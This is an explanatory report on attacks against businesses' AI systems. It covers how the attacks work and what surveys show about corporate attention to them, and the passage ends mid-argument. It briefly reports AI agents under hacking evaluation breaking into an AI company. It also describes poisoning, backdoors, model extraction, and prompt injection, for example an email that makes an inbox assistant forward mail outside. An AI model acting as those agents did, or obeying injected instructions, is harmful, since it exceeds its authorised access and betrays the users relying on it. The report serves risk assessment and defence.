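# Attacks on AI systems in business: how much attention they get and how to assess the risk

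## What an attack on an AI system is

An attack on an AI system is a deliberate attempt to exploit how a model learns from data or how it responds to its input. The attacker may want wrong answers, confidential information or a model that no longer works properly. Banks use AI models to flag fraud, mail providers use them to filter spam, and many companies now use them to answer customers. Adversarial machine learning is the study of these attacks and of defences against them. The field predates today's chatbots. Researchers had shown how to fool spam filters by 2004, and in 2006 they corrupted the training data of a system that recognised computer worms.

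Much of the vocabulary for describing attacks on AI systems comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. Its taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), limits the field to attacks that exploit "the statistical, data-based nature" of machine learning systems. This excludes much of what people mean when they talk about AI and security.

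### What the definition leaves out

An attack counts as an attack on an AI system only if an AI system is the target, whoever or whatever the attacker is. A criminal who uses a chatbot to write phishing emails is attacking the people who receive them, who need not own any AI, so this does not count. The same applies when the break-in is carried out by AI agents, which are language models that can take actions through tools, such as sending email or issuing refunds. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to an August report by the testing organisation METR. AI was the attacker, so the case does not count, even though the victim was an AI company. If the agents had planted text to mislead another firm's model, that part would count.

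The definition also excludes ordinary breaches. Stealing a password and copying a customer database from the server where a model runs is a conventional break-in, and Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the platform to existing cybersecurity taxonomies. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) likewise describes adversarial attacks as focused narrowly on the model or its data. Ordinary breaches and attacks on AI systems require different defences, and often different people are responsible for them. The distinction can still look artificial from inside a company, because a thief who copies the model file gets everything a rival could reconstruct by querying the model, and gets it faster.

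The last exclusion is failure with no attacker, such as a chatbot that invents a refund policy or a credit model that gets worse as the economy changes. Engineers call these safety problems and reserve "security" for failures that somebody causes on purpose. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) found that the practitioners they surveyed conflated the two, which is a reason to be careful with any figure on "AI incidents".

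A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce output its owner has tried to block. Vassilev and colleagues count it as an attack with a separate goal, "misuse enablement". Jailbreaks can involve both attacking an AI system and using AI as a tool. For example, a criminal who jailbreaks a company's chatbot to write malware is attacking that company's AI system, and if he then sends the malware to someone else, he is using AI as a tool.

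### How each attack works

The NIST taxonomy first separates predictive systems, which classify or forecast, from generative ones, which produce text or images. It then sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. An attack can harm integrity (the system gives answers that serve the attacker), availability (legitimate users cannot rely on the system) or confidentiality. Vassilev and colleagues call confidentiality "privacy" because researchers in the field have long used that word for leaks of both training data and model details.

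Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. The main division is between white-box attacks, in which the attacker has access to the model's parameters (the numbers set during training), and black-box attacks, in which the attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. Gray-box attacks fall in between, for instance when the attacker knows the model's design but not its parameters.

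Evasion means changing an input so that a trained model gives a wrong answer. If the model is a function *f* and the original input is *x*, the attacker looks for the smallest change *δ* such that *f*(*x* + *δ*) = *t*, where *t* is the answer the attacker wants. In a white-box attack, the attacker can calculate how each small change would shift the output and change the input in the most useful direction. A black-box attacker either tries variants and watches the answers, which typically takes fewer than 1,000 queries with recent methods, or builds a substitute model, finds an input that fools it, and uses that input on the real target. Attacks on businesses can be much cruder and need no mathematics. For example, a criminal might crop or blur the logo on a fake bank login page until a company's phishing detector lets the page through.

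Poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker tampers with training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. Suppose a company's spam filter keeps learning from incoming mail. An attacker can harm its availability by sending spam full of words that appear in legitimate business correspondence. The filter learns to treat those words as signs of spam, and real orders start landing in the junk folder. A targeted attack harms integrity by changing the model's answers in a few chosen cases while leaving its overall performance intact. An attacker can poison training data without getting inside the company. Some large training sets are lists of web addresses, and an attacker can buy some of the domains and replace their content.

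A backdoor is a hidden pattern planted in a model that triggers an output the attacker chose. In an early demonstration in 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels. The trained classifier then gave the attacker's label to any image with the patch. Later work used sunglasses and earrings as triggers for face recognition, so a face-recognition lock that a business buys for its office could open for anyone wearing the right glasses. The lock would work normally for everyone else and pass an ordinary accuracy test. Further training by the buyer may not remove the backdoor, since researchers have built backdoors that survive it.

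Model extraction, also called model stealing, means copying a model's behaviour by querying it and recording the answers. If a lender sells credit scores through an online interface, for example, a rival can submit thousands of invented applicants, record the scores and train its own model on them. Vassilev and colleagues use the term more broadly, for any attack that extracts details of a model's design or parameters. They regard an exact copy as impossible, though an attacker can build a model that performs similarly. The attacker can also study the copy's internals to prepare evasion attacks on the original.

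Membership inference means working out from a model's answers whether a given record was in its training data. Models tend to make smaller errors on records they trained on. In one common method, the attacker therefore measures the model's error on the record (its "loss") and guesses that the record was in the training data if the loss is below a threshold, such as the average loss on training examples. If a clinic trains a model only on patients with a rare disease and lets outsiders query it, an attacker who correctly guesses that a person's record was in the training data learns that the person has the disease.

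Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. A chatbot's developer writes instructions for it, called the system prompt, and the model receives these together with whatever the user types. In direct injection, the attacker is the user. An online shop's customer might type text that overrides the instructions and makes the support bot disclose its system prompt or, if the bot is an agent with access to payments, issue a refund. Getting a bot to disclose its prompt is not especially hard. In research that Vassilev and colleagues cite, a small set of fixed queries extracted more than 60% of prompts for some combinations of model and dataset.

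In indirect injection, the attacker puts instructions in a document, email or web page that the model reads. For example, an attacker emails an employee whose AI assistant handles the inbox, and the message tells the assistant to forward certain emails to an outside address. The employee is the victim and has done nothing unusual. The message could also tell the assistant to send copies of the message to everyone in the address book.

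The table lists what each attack requires and what it harms. It draws on the NIST taxonomy and the threat models in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023). The last column is an inference from how the attacks work.

| Attack | What the attacker must reach | What is harmed | Who in the company would notice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
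| Evasion | Inputs; also parameters (white-box) or, usually, outputs (black-box) | Integrity | The fraud or security team, usually after a loss |
| Poisoning | Training data or its labels | Availability; integrity if targeted | Data scientists, if overall accuracy falls; perhaps nobody if targeted |
| Backdoor | Training data or parameters, and later the inputs | Integrity | Probably nobody until someone uses the trigger |
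| Model extraction | Inputs and outputs, over many queries | Confidentiality | The team running the interface, if it watches query volumes |
| Membership inference | Inputs and outputs, plus the record in question | Confidentiality | Probably nobody; the queries can look normal |
| Direct prompt injection | Inputs, as a user | Integrity, confidentiality or availability | Customer service, or whoever reads the chat logs |
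| Indirect prompt injection | Inputs, through content the model reads | Integrity, confidentiality or availability | The employee using the assistant, if the effect is visible |

### Why a patch seldom removes the weakness

An attacker who exploits a bug in ordinary software makes the program do something its programmer did not intend. Once someone corrects the faulty lines, the exploit stops working wherever the update is installed. An attack on a trained model exploits what the model learned, so there is no faulty line to correct. Training adjusts the parameters *ω* until the model's answers roughly match the examples, *f*(*X*, *ω*) ≈ *Y*, where *X* is the training inputs and *Y* is the corresponding answers.

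Vassilev and colleagues report that evasion may work because image classifiers rely on features that do not match human perception. Those features help the model classify ordinary images correctly, so removing them makes it less accurate. Backdoors pose a similar problem. One study in their review found that a defender cannot distinguish a backdoor from features that occur naturally in the data without assuming something about the attack. The model learned to associate the patch with a certain label in the same way it learned everything else.

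Prompt injection is the clearest case. It can be compared with SQL injection, an older attack in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can stop SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the data. Language models have no such separation. A model predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, as the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) explained in remarks quoted in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*. Developers can train a model to prioritise instructions, mark which text is data or try to detect injections. According to the NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, all of these methods try to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that does not make one. The agency prefers to call the model a "confusable deputy",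 meaning a privileged component that someone without those privileges can trick into acting for them.

Proposed defences have a poor record. Vassilev and colleagues describe one study that bypassed 10 methods for detecting manipulated inputs and another that got past 13 defences. Adversarial training, which adds manipulated examples with their correct labels to the training data, does make models more resistant, but usually also somewhat less accurate on normal inputs.

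At least one defence does come with a mathematical guarantee. Differential privacy, a technique that limits how much anyone can learn about a single training record, puts a bound on the success of membership inference, though it gives no guarantee against model extraction. Sources differ on poisoning partly because they are describing different attacks. Grosse and colleagues (2023) call defences against it well understood, but they mean attacks that lower a model's overall accuracy, which tend to show up in routine performance figures. Vassilev and colleagues call targeted poisoning notoriously hard to defend against.

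The practical advice on prompt injection is to limit the damage it can do. The NCSC, quoted by The Record, calls it a "residual risk" that no product can fully remove. The agency adds in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* that if a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model. For example, an assistant that can read email but not send it is still open to injection, but it has fewer ways to do harm.

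### Likelihood and impact

If companies cannot remove a weakness, they have to decide how much it matters. Vassilev and colleagues describe risk in terms of how far a potential event threatens a system and how severe the outcome would be. The usual shorthand multiplies the two:

risk = likelihood × impact

A hypothetical attack that has a 5% chance of happening in a year and would cost £400,000 carries a risk of £20,000 a year. The probability and the cost are both hard to estimate, and harder for AI systems than for ordinary software.

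The likelihood of a successful attack is harder to estimate for a model than for ordinary software. A company that runs ordinary software can often check whether it has the version with a known flaw. A model's flaw is a tendency that shows up only on some inputs, and nobody has a full list of those inputs. Testing helps, but it measures how often known attacks succeed on the day of the test. Vassilev and colleagues warn that evaluations may miss what an attacker with more time, resources or luck would find. Academic results can overstate the likelihood, since researchers often assume more access than real attackers get, as Grosse and colleagues (2023) concluded from a survey of practitioners.

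A success rate also doesn't measure how often anyone will try an attack. Attackers weigh the benefits against the money and effort required, which can fall suddenly when an attack developed on a freely available model also works on a commercial one. Past incidents would normally help a company estimate how often to expect attacks, but detecting manipulated inputs is about as hard as building a model that resists them, so a company with no recorded attacks may have failed to notice them.

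The impact of an attack depends heavily on what the model is connected to and what it is permitted to do. The same injected sentence might spoil a summary in one product and send customer records to a stranger in another, because the developers granted different permissions. Impact also changes whenever someone connects a new tool or data source, even if the model stays the same. Many companies build on the same few general-purpose models, so one weakness can reach many applications at once. Some harms are also hard to value in money. If a rival copies a lender's scoring model, the lender still has the model and may never learn of the copy, so the loss would appear, if at all, as customers who went elsewhere.

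## How much attention businesses give these attacks

People who say that businesses neglect attacks on AI systems may mean that managers have not heard of the attacks or are not worried about them. They may also mean that companies do not commit money or staff to the problem, that they put AI systems into use without testing them, or that they keep quiet when an attack happens. A company can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. For example, its board may discuss AI security at every meeting and still approve a chatbot that nobody has tried to break.

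In 2020 and 2022, before most companies had a chatbot, researchers questioned people who built or secured models. The surveys from 2025 and 2026 are much larger, but most were of executives, and the questions were often about "AI" in general. A higher number in a later survey may therefore reflect a change in the respondents or the questions.

### Awareness

Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), a team at Microsoft, interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, and only five said they had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning. At each organisation, the team spoke to a developer who built models and to the person responsible for security, who were sometimes the same person.

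That number is low for this group. The team had chosen organisations with fairly mature machine learning, including 10 in cybersecurity and 12 in fields such as healthcare, banking and government. Many of the security analysts assumed that the makers of popular model-building toolkits had already hardened them against attack.

Two years later, Grosse and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 practitioners, most of them engineers, researchers and data scientists. Of these, 82% claimed knowledge of machine learning, 34.5% of security and only 28.7% of adversarial machine learning. The last figure was probably lower among practitioners in general, because the researchers recruited through their own contacts and through online communities, one of them for users of a toolbox that tests models against attacks. Nine people also declined after seeing the questionnaire because they felt they knew too little,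 had no exposure to the topic or thought it irrelevant to their work.

Executives today have at least heard that AI systems can be attacked. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), produced with the consultancy Accenture, 87% of respondents said the risk from "AI vulnerabilities" had increased over the past year. The survey ran from late August to 1 October 2025, and its respondents included executives, academics, civil society and public-sector security leaders. In *AI drives digital transformation*, from the accounting and consulting firm PwC, 67% of security executives said generative AI had given attackers more ways into their organisation.

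Recognising a risk requires much less than the working knowledge that Kumar and colleagues asked about. An executive can agree that AI creates new openings for attackers without knowing how poisoning works or which of the company's models learn from outside data. The recent figures don't show whether the people who build and secure the models know more than they did in 2022.

### Stated concern

All 28 organisations in the Microsoft study said the security of their AI systems mattered to the business. But when Kumar and colleagues asked about priorities, ordinary security came first. One analyst named targeted phishing and malware as the main threats and said attacks on models looked "futuristic".

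The team also asked each organisation which attack would hurt it most. Ten chose poisoning, six chose model stealing and two chose evasion by altered digital inputs. The team suggests poisoning came first because people remembered Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users manipulated into posting abuse in 2016. The published counts add up to 29, but there were 28 organisations and each could choose only one attack, so at least one count is wrong. The numbers are too small for the ranking below poisoning to mean much.

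Grosse and colleagues (2022) asked participants about their concerns before naming any attack, which makes the answers more useful than most. In replies about the most pressing security challenges in daily work, they counted 21 mentions of attacks on machine learning and 35 of other security problems, such as controlling access to a system. The largest group, with 52 mentions, concerned data leaks, sensitive records and the difficulty of sharing data safely. Only seven mentions were of poisoning, three of evasion and one of model stealing.

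Only 17.2% of the practitioners thought an attack on their AI systems within the next 12 months was likely or very likely, while about half rated the likelihood low or very low. In answer to a separate question, 24 people (17.3%) said that somebody had already circumvented one of their AI systems. Their answers don't show that 17.3% of companies have suffered an attack on a model. When Grosse and colleagues asked them to describe what had happened, nine gave no usable detail, six described data breaches, and four described something unrelated to machine learning, such as criminals using the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency.

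The remaining five replies, or 3.6% of the sample, described an attack on the learning system itself. Two concerned image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, though the respondents doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. The other three described job seekers gaming a recruitment system, someone retraining a system to give false outputs, and workers hired to label training data stalling or sabotaging the work because they feared that automation would replace them. The last case shows that a partner's employee with a grievance may poison training data.

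Practitioners who knew about adversarial machine learning rated individual attacks as more relevant than others did. Low awareness may therefore explain some of the low concern in 2022, although people who were already worried may also have been more likely to learn about the subject.

By 2025, chief executives had begun to cite AI vulnerabilities as a cyber risk. In the World Economic Forum's survey, they ranked them second among cyber risks to their organisation, behind fraud and phishing. Chief information security officers (CISOs), who run the defences, ranked ransomware, supply chain disruption and flaws in ordinary software as their top three, which suggests they were less worried about AI than chief executives were.

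Even the chief executives were mostly concerned about AI security issues other than attacks on AI systems. When the World Economic Forum asked which security issue related to generative AI concerned them most, 30% chose leaks of personal data, 28% chose the growing capabilities of attackers, and only 15% chose the technical security of the AI systems themselves. The survey included 105 chief executives, so 15% is about 16 people (World Economic Forum, *Cyber-Enabled Fraud Is Now One of the Most Pervasive Global Threats*, 2026).

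The Forum also reports that chief executives of highly resilient organisations rank AI vulnerabilities first, while those of insufficiently resilient ones rank them fourth. It suggests that resilient organisations are more attuned to new risks, but the groups look too small to support that conclusion. The published percentages are all close to multiples of 1/16 for the less resilient group and 1/27 for the resilient group, which suggests that the groups had roughly 16 and 27 people.

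The strongest evidence of concern is from PwC's *2027 Global Digital Trust Insights* (October 2026), a survey of 3,934 business and technology leaders in 71 countries, conducted between May and July. Half of the security leaders named attacks on AI systems as one of their biggest preparedness gaps, ahead of cloud threats (40%), breaches through third parties (34%) and ransomware (33%). Help Net Security's *Botnets, adversarial attacks and data poisoning top leaders' AI threat list* specifies that this half were security and technology executives who ranked such attacks among their top five gaps.

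A year earlier, cloud vulnerabilities (33%), attacks on connected products (28%) and third-party breaches (27%) led the global list, according to PwC's *Digital Trust Insights Survey 2026*. The percentages from the two years are not comparable, because PwC's *2026 Global Digital Trust Insights* counted only threats that leaders ranked in their top three, and counting fewer threats per leader lowers every share. The change in ranking is more informative if PwC offered the same list of threats both times.

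Feeling unprepared for an attack is different from expecting one. A security chief may have a well-rehearsed plan for ransomware and none for prompt injection, yet still think a ransomware attack is far more likely. PwC's respondents also come largely from big companies, and 36% work for firms with at least $5 billion in revenue. Even so, large companies are evidently talking about attacks on AI.

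### Money and staff

In 2020, only six of the 28 organisations that Kumar and colleagues interviewed were ready to assign staff to deal with attacks on AI systems. All six were large organisations or government bodies.

The 2026 budget figures are more encouraging, but they don't show how much money will go to protecting AI systems. In PwC's survey, 84% of security and finance leaders expected their cyber budget to increase, and 58% of security leaders ranked AI among their top budget priorities. A company with an AI security budget might pay someone to attack its own chatbot and fix what they find, or it might buy an AI product that looks for intruders on the network. Only the first protects an AI system. PwC's respondents clearly had the second in mind as well, since half ranked threat detection among their top priorities for using AI in defence.

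A narrower PwC question gives a better idea of the demand for protecting AI. Asked what was influencing spending priorities for the coming year, 45% of respondents ranked securing AI and autonomous agents among the main factors, compared with 46% for defending against attackers who use AI and 51% for data protection and trust. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Threats Top Cybersecurity Preparedness Gap, PwC Finds* lists leaders' first priorities for AI as governance (42%), hardening the platforms it runs on (38%) and securing the supply chain (35%). Governance often means policies and committees, which don't necessarily lead to anyone testing a model.

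IBM's figures have a similar problem. IBM (2026) reported that in a follow-up study in May 2026, 85% of organisations said they planned to increase security spending after learning how good the most advanced AI models had become at hacking. This spending is for defending against attackers who use AI. Some of it may also pay for protecting AI models, but the figure does not separate the two.

Staffing is harder to judge, partly because companies disagree about whose job this is. Of the chief executives and security and risk leaders in PwC's survey, 29% said the technology function is accountable for governing AI and managing its risks, 26% named a dedicated AI leader or team, and only 17% named the CISO or security function. A third had created a dedicated AI role such as chief AI officer, according to Infosecurity Magazine. A chief AI officer is likely to spend much of their time on adoption,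 so having one is weak evidence that anyone is looking for attacks.

These figures measure what leaders expect and rank highly, not how much money or how many people their companies commit. A company can rank AI security in its top five and spend very little on it. Leaders' stated willingness to spend has probably risen since 2020, given how large the difference is, but how much companies spend on protecting models remains unknown.

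### Testing before deployment

Kumar and colleagues are often quoted as finding that 25 of 28 organisations lacked the tools to secure their machine learning systems. That number appears in their paper's introduction, but the findings section gives 22 of 25, because three government organisations did not answer the question satisfactorily. The higher count seems to include those three as organisations without tools. The correct figure to cite is 22 of 25, though the difference is small (88% rather than 89%) and does not affect the conclusion.

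The heading of the paper's accompanying table is also a different question, whether the organisation secures its machine learning systems today. Three said yes and 22 said no. In 2020, most of these organisations apparently both lacked tools and took no action, which are separate failings.

Grosse and colleagues (2022) asked practitioners how many protective measures from a list their organisation had in place, such as documentation, fail-safe plans and incident response. Organisations tended to have more of them if they had already experienced a circumvention, thought an attack likely or had used machine learning for longer. Organisation size made no significant difference. The list included general good practice as well as defences against attacks, so little can be concluded from it about testing specifically.

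The most encouraging recent figure is from the World Economic Forum's survey. The share of organisations with a process to assess the security of AI tools before deploying them rose from 37% in the 2025 edition to 64% in the 2026 edition. That 64% includes 40% that reported periodic reviews and 24% that reported a single review. Another 29% had no process and 7% did not know.

The 2026 edition had 804 qualified respondents, while the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2025* (2025) had only 321. The rise of 27 percentage points is too large to be due to sampling chance alone, but some of it could come from a different mix of organisations. The meaning of "assess" matters more. A company can truthfully say it has a process whether it hires specialists to spend two weeks attacking a support bot or sends the supplier a questionnaire and files the answers.

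The UK government's figures are far lower. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT)'s *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) found that 31% of UK businesses were using, adopting or actively considering AI. Only 24% of those had security practices or processes to manage the risks, which is roughly 7% of all UK businesses. According to a summary by the law firm Alston & Bird, a third of businesses had no plans to introduce such practices, though it is unclear whether this means a third of all businesses or of those interested in AI.

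The UK survey represents ordinary companies better than the others because it used a random sample, according to DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026 technical report*. The World Economic Forum surveyed leaders with an interest in cybersecurity, whereas most UK businesses are very small and many have no security staff. The group used to calculate the 24% also includes companies that were only considering AI, which may have had nothing to protect yet. But "risks from the use of AI" covers much more than attacks. A rule against pasting customer records into a public chatbot would count, so the share of companies that had tried to attack their own systems must be smaller.

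This lack of attention may also extend to cybersecurity in general. Only 30% of UK businesses had carried out any cybersecurity risk assessment, even though 72% said security was a high priority for senior management. A small firm that has never assessed the risks to its other systems, such as email, is unlikely to start with its chatbot.

Basic controls are missing in larger organisations too. In IBM's 2026 study, 92% of the companies that had an AI-related incident had inadequate access controls for their AI systems (Joos, 2026, *IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic access controls*). The share among all companies is probably lower, because this figure covers only those that had an incident. In PwC's survey, the average company had fully adopted three of seven measures for managing data risk, and only 5% had adopted all seven, down from 7% a year earlier.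 Those measures protect data in general, but a company that does not control its data will also find it hard to keep an attacker out of its training data.

### Public disclosure

Disclosure is the measure with the least evidence. The best available clue about attacks on models is that Grosse and colleagues (2022) describe their study as the first to publish an estimate of machine learning security incidents that the media had not covered. Even in an anonymous survey, many respondents who reported a circumvention gave no usable details, and one person declined to take part because of confidentiality.

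For cyber incidents in general, DSIT found that 81% of UK businesses told their directors after a breach or attack, but only 40% reported their most disruptive one to anyone outside the organisation. Reporting to a bank or the police would count, so the share that told the public is presumably lower. Attacks on AI models may be even less visible, since companies may not notice them.

Listed companies in the United States have to describe their material risks in their annual reports, but counting the filings that mention AI would overstate disclosure of attacks. A company that lists AI as a risk may be referring to competitors, new regulation or a chatbot that makes things up, and lawyers add general warnings whether or not anything has happened. A useful count would distinguish between filings that describe an attack on a model, filings that only mention the possibility of one, and filings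 that mention AI for other reasons.

### How wording inflates the figures

Public reports overstate several of these survey results. Infosecurity Magazine reported that 52% of respondents said adversarial attacks "represent the biggest cyber preparedness gap". In PwC's results, 52% put adversarial attacks among the AI-enabled attacks they were least prepared for, while 53% listed botnets and 52% listed data poisoning. Each person could list five attacks, according to Help Net Security, so the 52% figure doesn't show how many considered adversarial attacks their biggest gap.

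PwC adds to the confusion by putting adversarial attacks and data poisoning in the same "AI-enabled" category as botnets directed by AI, although an attacker may not need AI to poison data.

In a World Economic Forum survey, 87% of respondents said the risk from AI vulnerabilities had increased, the largest share for any cyber risk. Fraud and phishing came next at 77%. The Forum writes that the 87% identified AI vulnerabilities as the fastest-growing cyber risk, but respondents only said whether each risk had increased, decreased or stayed the same. Someone who thought AI risk had risen slightly and fraud had risen sharply would still count towards the 87%.

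IBM's 2026 press release says that more than 20% of organisations reported a breach targeting AI models or applications, up from 13% in the previous year's release (IBM, 2025). The 2026 study covered 602 organisations, all of which had suffered a breach between March 2025 and February 2026, so the figure is a share of breached organisations, not of all companies.

The most common causes of those breaches were compromised applications, plug-ins and programming interfaces (27%) and badly configured cloud services (27%). Many of the breaches were not attacks on a model as the NIST taxonomy defines them, and Joos notes that the problem rarely starts with the model itself. The rise from 13% could simply mean that more companies now have AI applications to breach.

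Two of IBM's cost figures are also easy to confuse because both are $6 million. The press release gives that amount as the average cost of a breach in which the attacker used AI, mostly through deepfakes and malware. The web page for IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) gives it for "AI model inversion", an attack that reconstructs training data from a model's answers. Quoting $6 million as the cost of "an AI attack" is therefore ambiguous without specifying which figure is meant.

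Small samples can also produce confident headlines. CIOL's *PwC: AI Security Is India's Biggest Cyber Preparedness Gap Despite Rising Budgets* reports that 53% of Indian security and technology leaders named attacks on AI systems, against 47% for cloud threats. These leaders were only part of an Indian sample of 99 people, so the two threats could have tied if three or four leaders had answered differently.

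Most of the organisations behind these surveys sell something that the results might encourage people to buy.

| Survey | Who answered | Who is behind it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kumar and colleagues, 2020 | Developers and security staff at 28 organisations | Microsoft, which sells AI services and security products |
| Grosse and colleagues, 2022 | 139 practitioners, recruited through contacts and online communities | Academic researchers and one author at a company, QuantPi |
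| World Economic Forum, January 2026 | 804 leaders and experts in 92 countries | The Forum and Accenture, which sells security consulting |
| DSIT, April 2026 | A random sample of UK businesses, with charities and schools surveyed alongside | The UK government; Ipsos carried out the research |
| IBM, July 2026 | 602 organisations that had suffered a breach | IBM, which sells security software; the Ponemon Institute carried out the research |
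| PwC, October 2026 | 3,934 business and technology leaders in 71 countries | PwC, which sells consulting and managed security services |

A seller can run an honest survey, and PwC and IBM both publish enough about their samples for a careful reader to spot the limits. Their commercial interest is easier to see in their headlines and advice. PwC says that managed services "have become essential" and reports that AI tops the list of areas where security leaders want them. IBM, which sells AI and automation tools for security, reports that companies using such tools in their security operations cut breach costs by almost $2 million on average.

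### Where a gap remains

The gap is clearest in testing. In the World Economic Forum's sample, which probably favours well-prepared organisations, 29% had no process for assessing AI tools before deployment. In the UK's random sample, only 24% of businesses interested in AI had any practices for managing its risks. Neither survey shows how many companies have tried to attack their own systems.

Businesses seem to fall short more in testing for attacks on AI systems than in discussing them. They probably also disclose too little, but the evidence is mostly about cyber incidents in general. Companies say they intend to commit more money and staff, but there are no spending figures to check this against. Most executives at large companies are now aware of these attacks and say they are concerned, though practitioners may well still have the low level of technical knowledge that researchers found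 in 2020 and 2022.

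## Why these attacks get low priority, and whether that is reasonable

A company may do little about attacks on its AI systems because it has studied the risk and found it small, or because nobody there has the job of studying it. Interviews with people who build models mostly support the second explanation. The low priority could still be right, since a risk that nobody has studied may be small.

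### Nobody's job

In *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (2023), Mink, Kaur and colleagues interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers to find out why so few companies defend their models. They recruited through the freelancing site Upwork without mentioning security, so their sample probably includes fewer people with a special interest in security than most surveys on the subject do, though freelancers may not be typical either. Nearly half of the participants did not know about adversarial machine learning, and only one had put a defence in place.

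Several participants had no contact with their company's security staff. A data scientist in banking said that data scientists and security staff had never worked on a project together and lived in "two different sets of worlds". Some data scientists also could not say how colleagues had collected the training data, and a data engineer knew little about the models the data was for.

A backdoor can easily go unnoticed in an organisation like this. The attacker plants it while the company is collecting data, and the company has to catch it then or during training. The damage appears only once the model is in use, when a different team may be responsible for it.

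When Mink and colleagues asked who was responsible for protecting the models, participants named a security programmer, the web developers, the IT department and the owner of the company. Only one participant worked somewhere with a team dedicated to attacks on models. Another had removed private information from a dataset without being asked, which protected the people in it, but only because one employee chose to do so. Executives also disagreed when PwC asked who was accountable for AI risk.

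Mink and colleagues summarise earlier interviews from *Industrial practitioners’ mental models of adversarial machine learning* (Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues, 2021), in which some practitioners also placed the responsibility elsewhere. They considered ordinary security threats more relevant, and only some of them mentioned any defence specific to attacks on models.

Training does little to help. In the study by Mink and colleagues, participants' compulsory security courses covered passwords and phishing, and none of the participants had seen attacks on models discussed in an online course.

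Some security staff now know more than this. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) is based on interviews between January 2025 and April 2026 with 25 people who work in security operations centres, the teams that monitor an organisation's systems for intruders. The researchers deliberately left prompt injection and poisoning off their list of risks to discuss, but participants kept bringing them up. Everyone in the sample had experience with language models, so they were probably better informed than most of their profession. They were also discussing tools for their own work, so the interviews don't show that they talk to the colleagues who build models for the rest of the company.

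### The belief that someone has already dealt with it

The banking data scientist in Mink and colleagues' study was not worried about attacks on models because the security team would be the "first line of defense". But the bank's clients could submit inputs to its models and receive the outputs, so a dishonest client could try to extract training data without breaching the security team's defenses.

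Another participant worked for a contractor that offered its models through an online interface. He thought evasion was possible only if an attacker first gained deep access to the company's systems. In fact, anyone who can use such an interface can attempt a black-box attack.

Both participants had heard of the attacks, so raising awareness alone would not have corrected the mistake. Appel (2025) describes the same problem more generally in a review of the research, *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, noting that practitioners who don't separate model security from ordinary IT security tend to overestimate what their existing measures can do.

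Companies also trust their suppliers. The security analysts in Kumar and colleagues' study, for example, trusted the makers of model-building toolkits. Many of the practitioners in Mink and colleagues' study said they would look for ready-made defences if they needed any, for instance in a popular code library or on their cloud platform, but none of them knew of such a tool or had used one.

A buyer who wants to check what the supplier has done will often find no documentation of it. According to Appel, the existing standards for documenting models don't cover security. A 2022 study described in the same review looked at model cards, which are short standard summaries of what a model does and where it fails. Fewer than half of the models had a card, and fewer than 20% of the cards had anything in the section on risks, limitations and biases.

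### Deadlines and budgets

Even a team that understands the attacks may lack the time or money to defend against them. One engineer told Mink and colleagues that projects were "squeezed into very short time intervals", leaving no time or energy for security. A participant who worked on defence contracts thought a company would need three or four specialists and spend millions of dollars a year in total. That is far more than a small firm could pay to protect a product recommender.

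Some defences also make a model less accurate. One participant thought customers would accept this if the threat were serious enough to make the project fail. Another said that a bank would not, because less accurate predictions cost it money, and that the security staff would have to adapt.

Competition adds to the pressure. The security staff interviewed by Thurner and colleagues were concerned about language models but very willing to adopt them, and felt that competitors left them little choice. In a 2026 survey by TrendAI, 67% of 3,700 decision-makers reported pressure to deploy AI. TrendAI sells security products, so it has an interest in that result, and feeling pressure to deploy doesn't mean skipping tests. But the interviews make it easy to believe that testing for attacks is among the first things cut when a deadline approaches, particularly if the client never asked for it.

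### Attacks nobody sees and losses other people bear

None of the 21 practitioners in Mink and colleagues' study monitored their models for attacks. Some tracked accuracy, compared this month's data with last month's or waited for clients to complain. These methods might catch poisoning that makes the whole model worse, but they would probably miss an attacker who gets a few altered inputs past the model.

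Testing before release also largely overlooked deliberate attacks. One data scientist invited colleagues to try to break each new model and promised a treat to anyone who succeeded. This is a good habit, but the tests that participants described mostly involved accidental problems, such as negative numbers or unusual formats. If a company neither tests nor monitors for attacks, a manager sees no recorded attacks and could reasonably decide to spend the money elsewhere.

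Companies may have even less incentive to defend against attacks when the losses fall on other people, though this is an economic argument that the interviews don't test. If a bank makes its credit model more robust but less accurate, the bank itself loses the revenue. If an attacker uses membership inference on a clinic's model, the patient suffers most of the harm and may never learn where the information came from. A company that counts only its own losses will therefore spend too little on defending against some attacks, even if it estimates their likelihood correctly. Fines, lawsuits and contracts can make the company bear part of the loss.

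### The case for low priority

This explains why companies give these attacks little attention, but it doesn't show that they should give them more. The sceptics have a good argument. First, researchers assume access that real attackers often lack.

Grosse and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 practitioners between April and July 2023. Each respondent picked one AI project and reported whether third parties could access its training data, inputs, model parameters or outputs. In 32.8% of cases, third parties could query the model and see its outputs. In 25.1%, they could access none of these, and in 7.4% they could submit inputs but not see the outputs.

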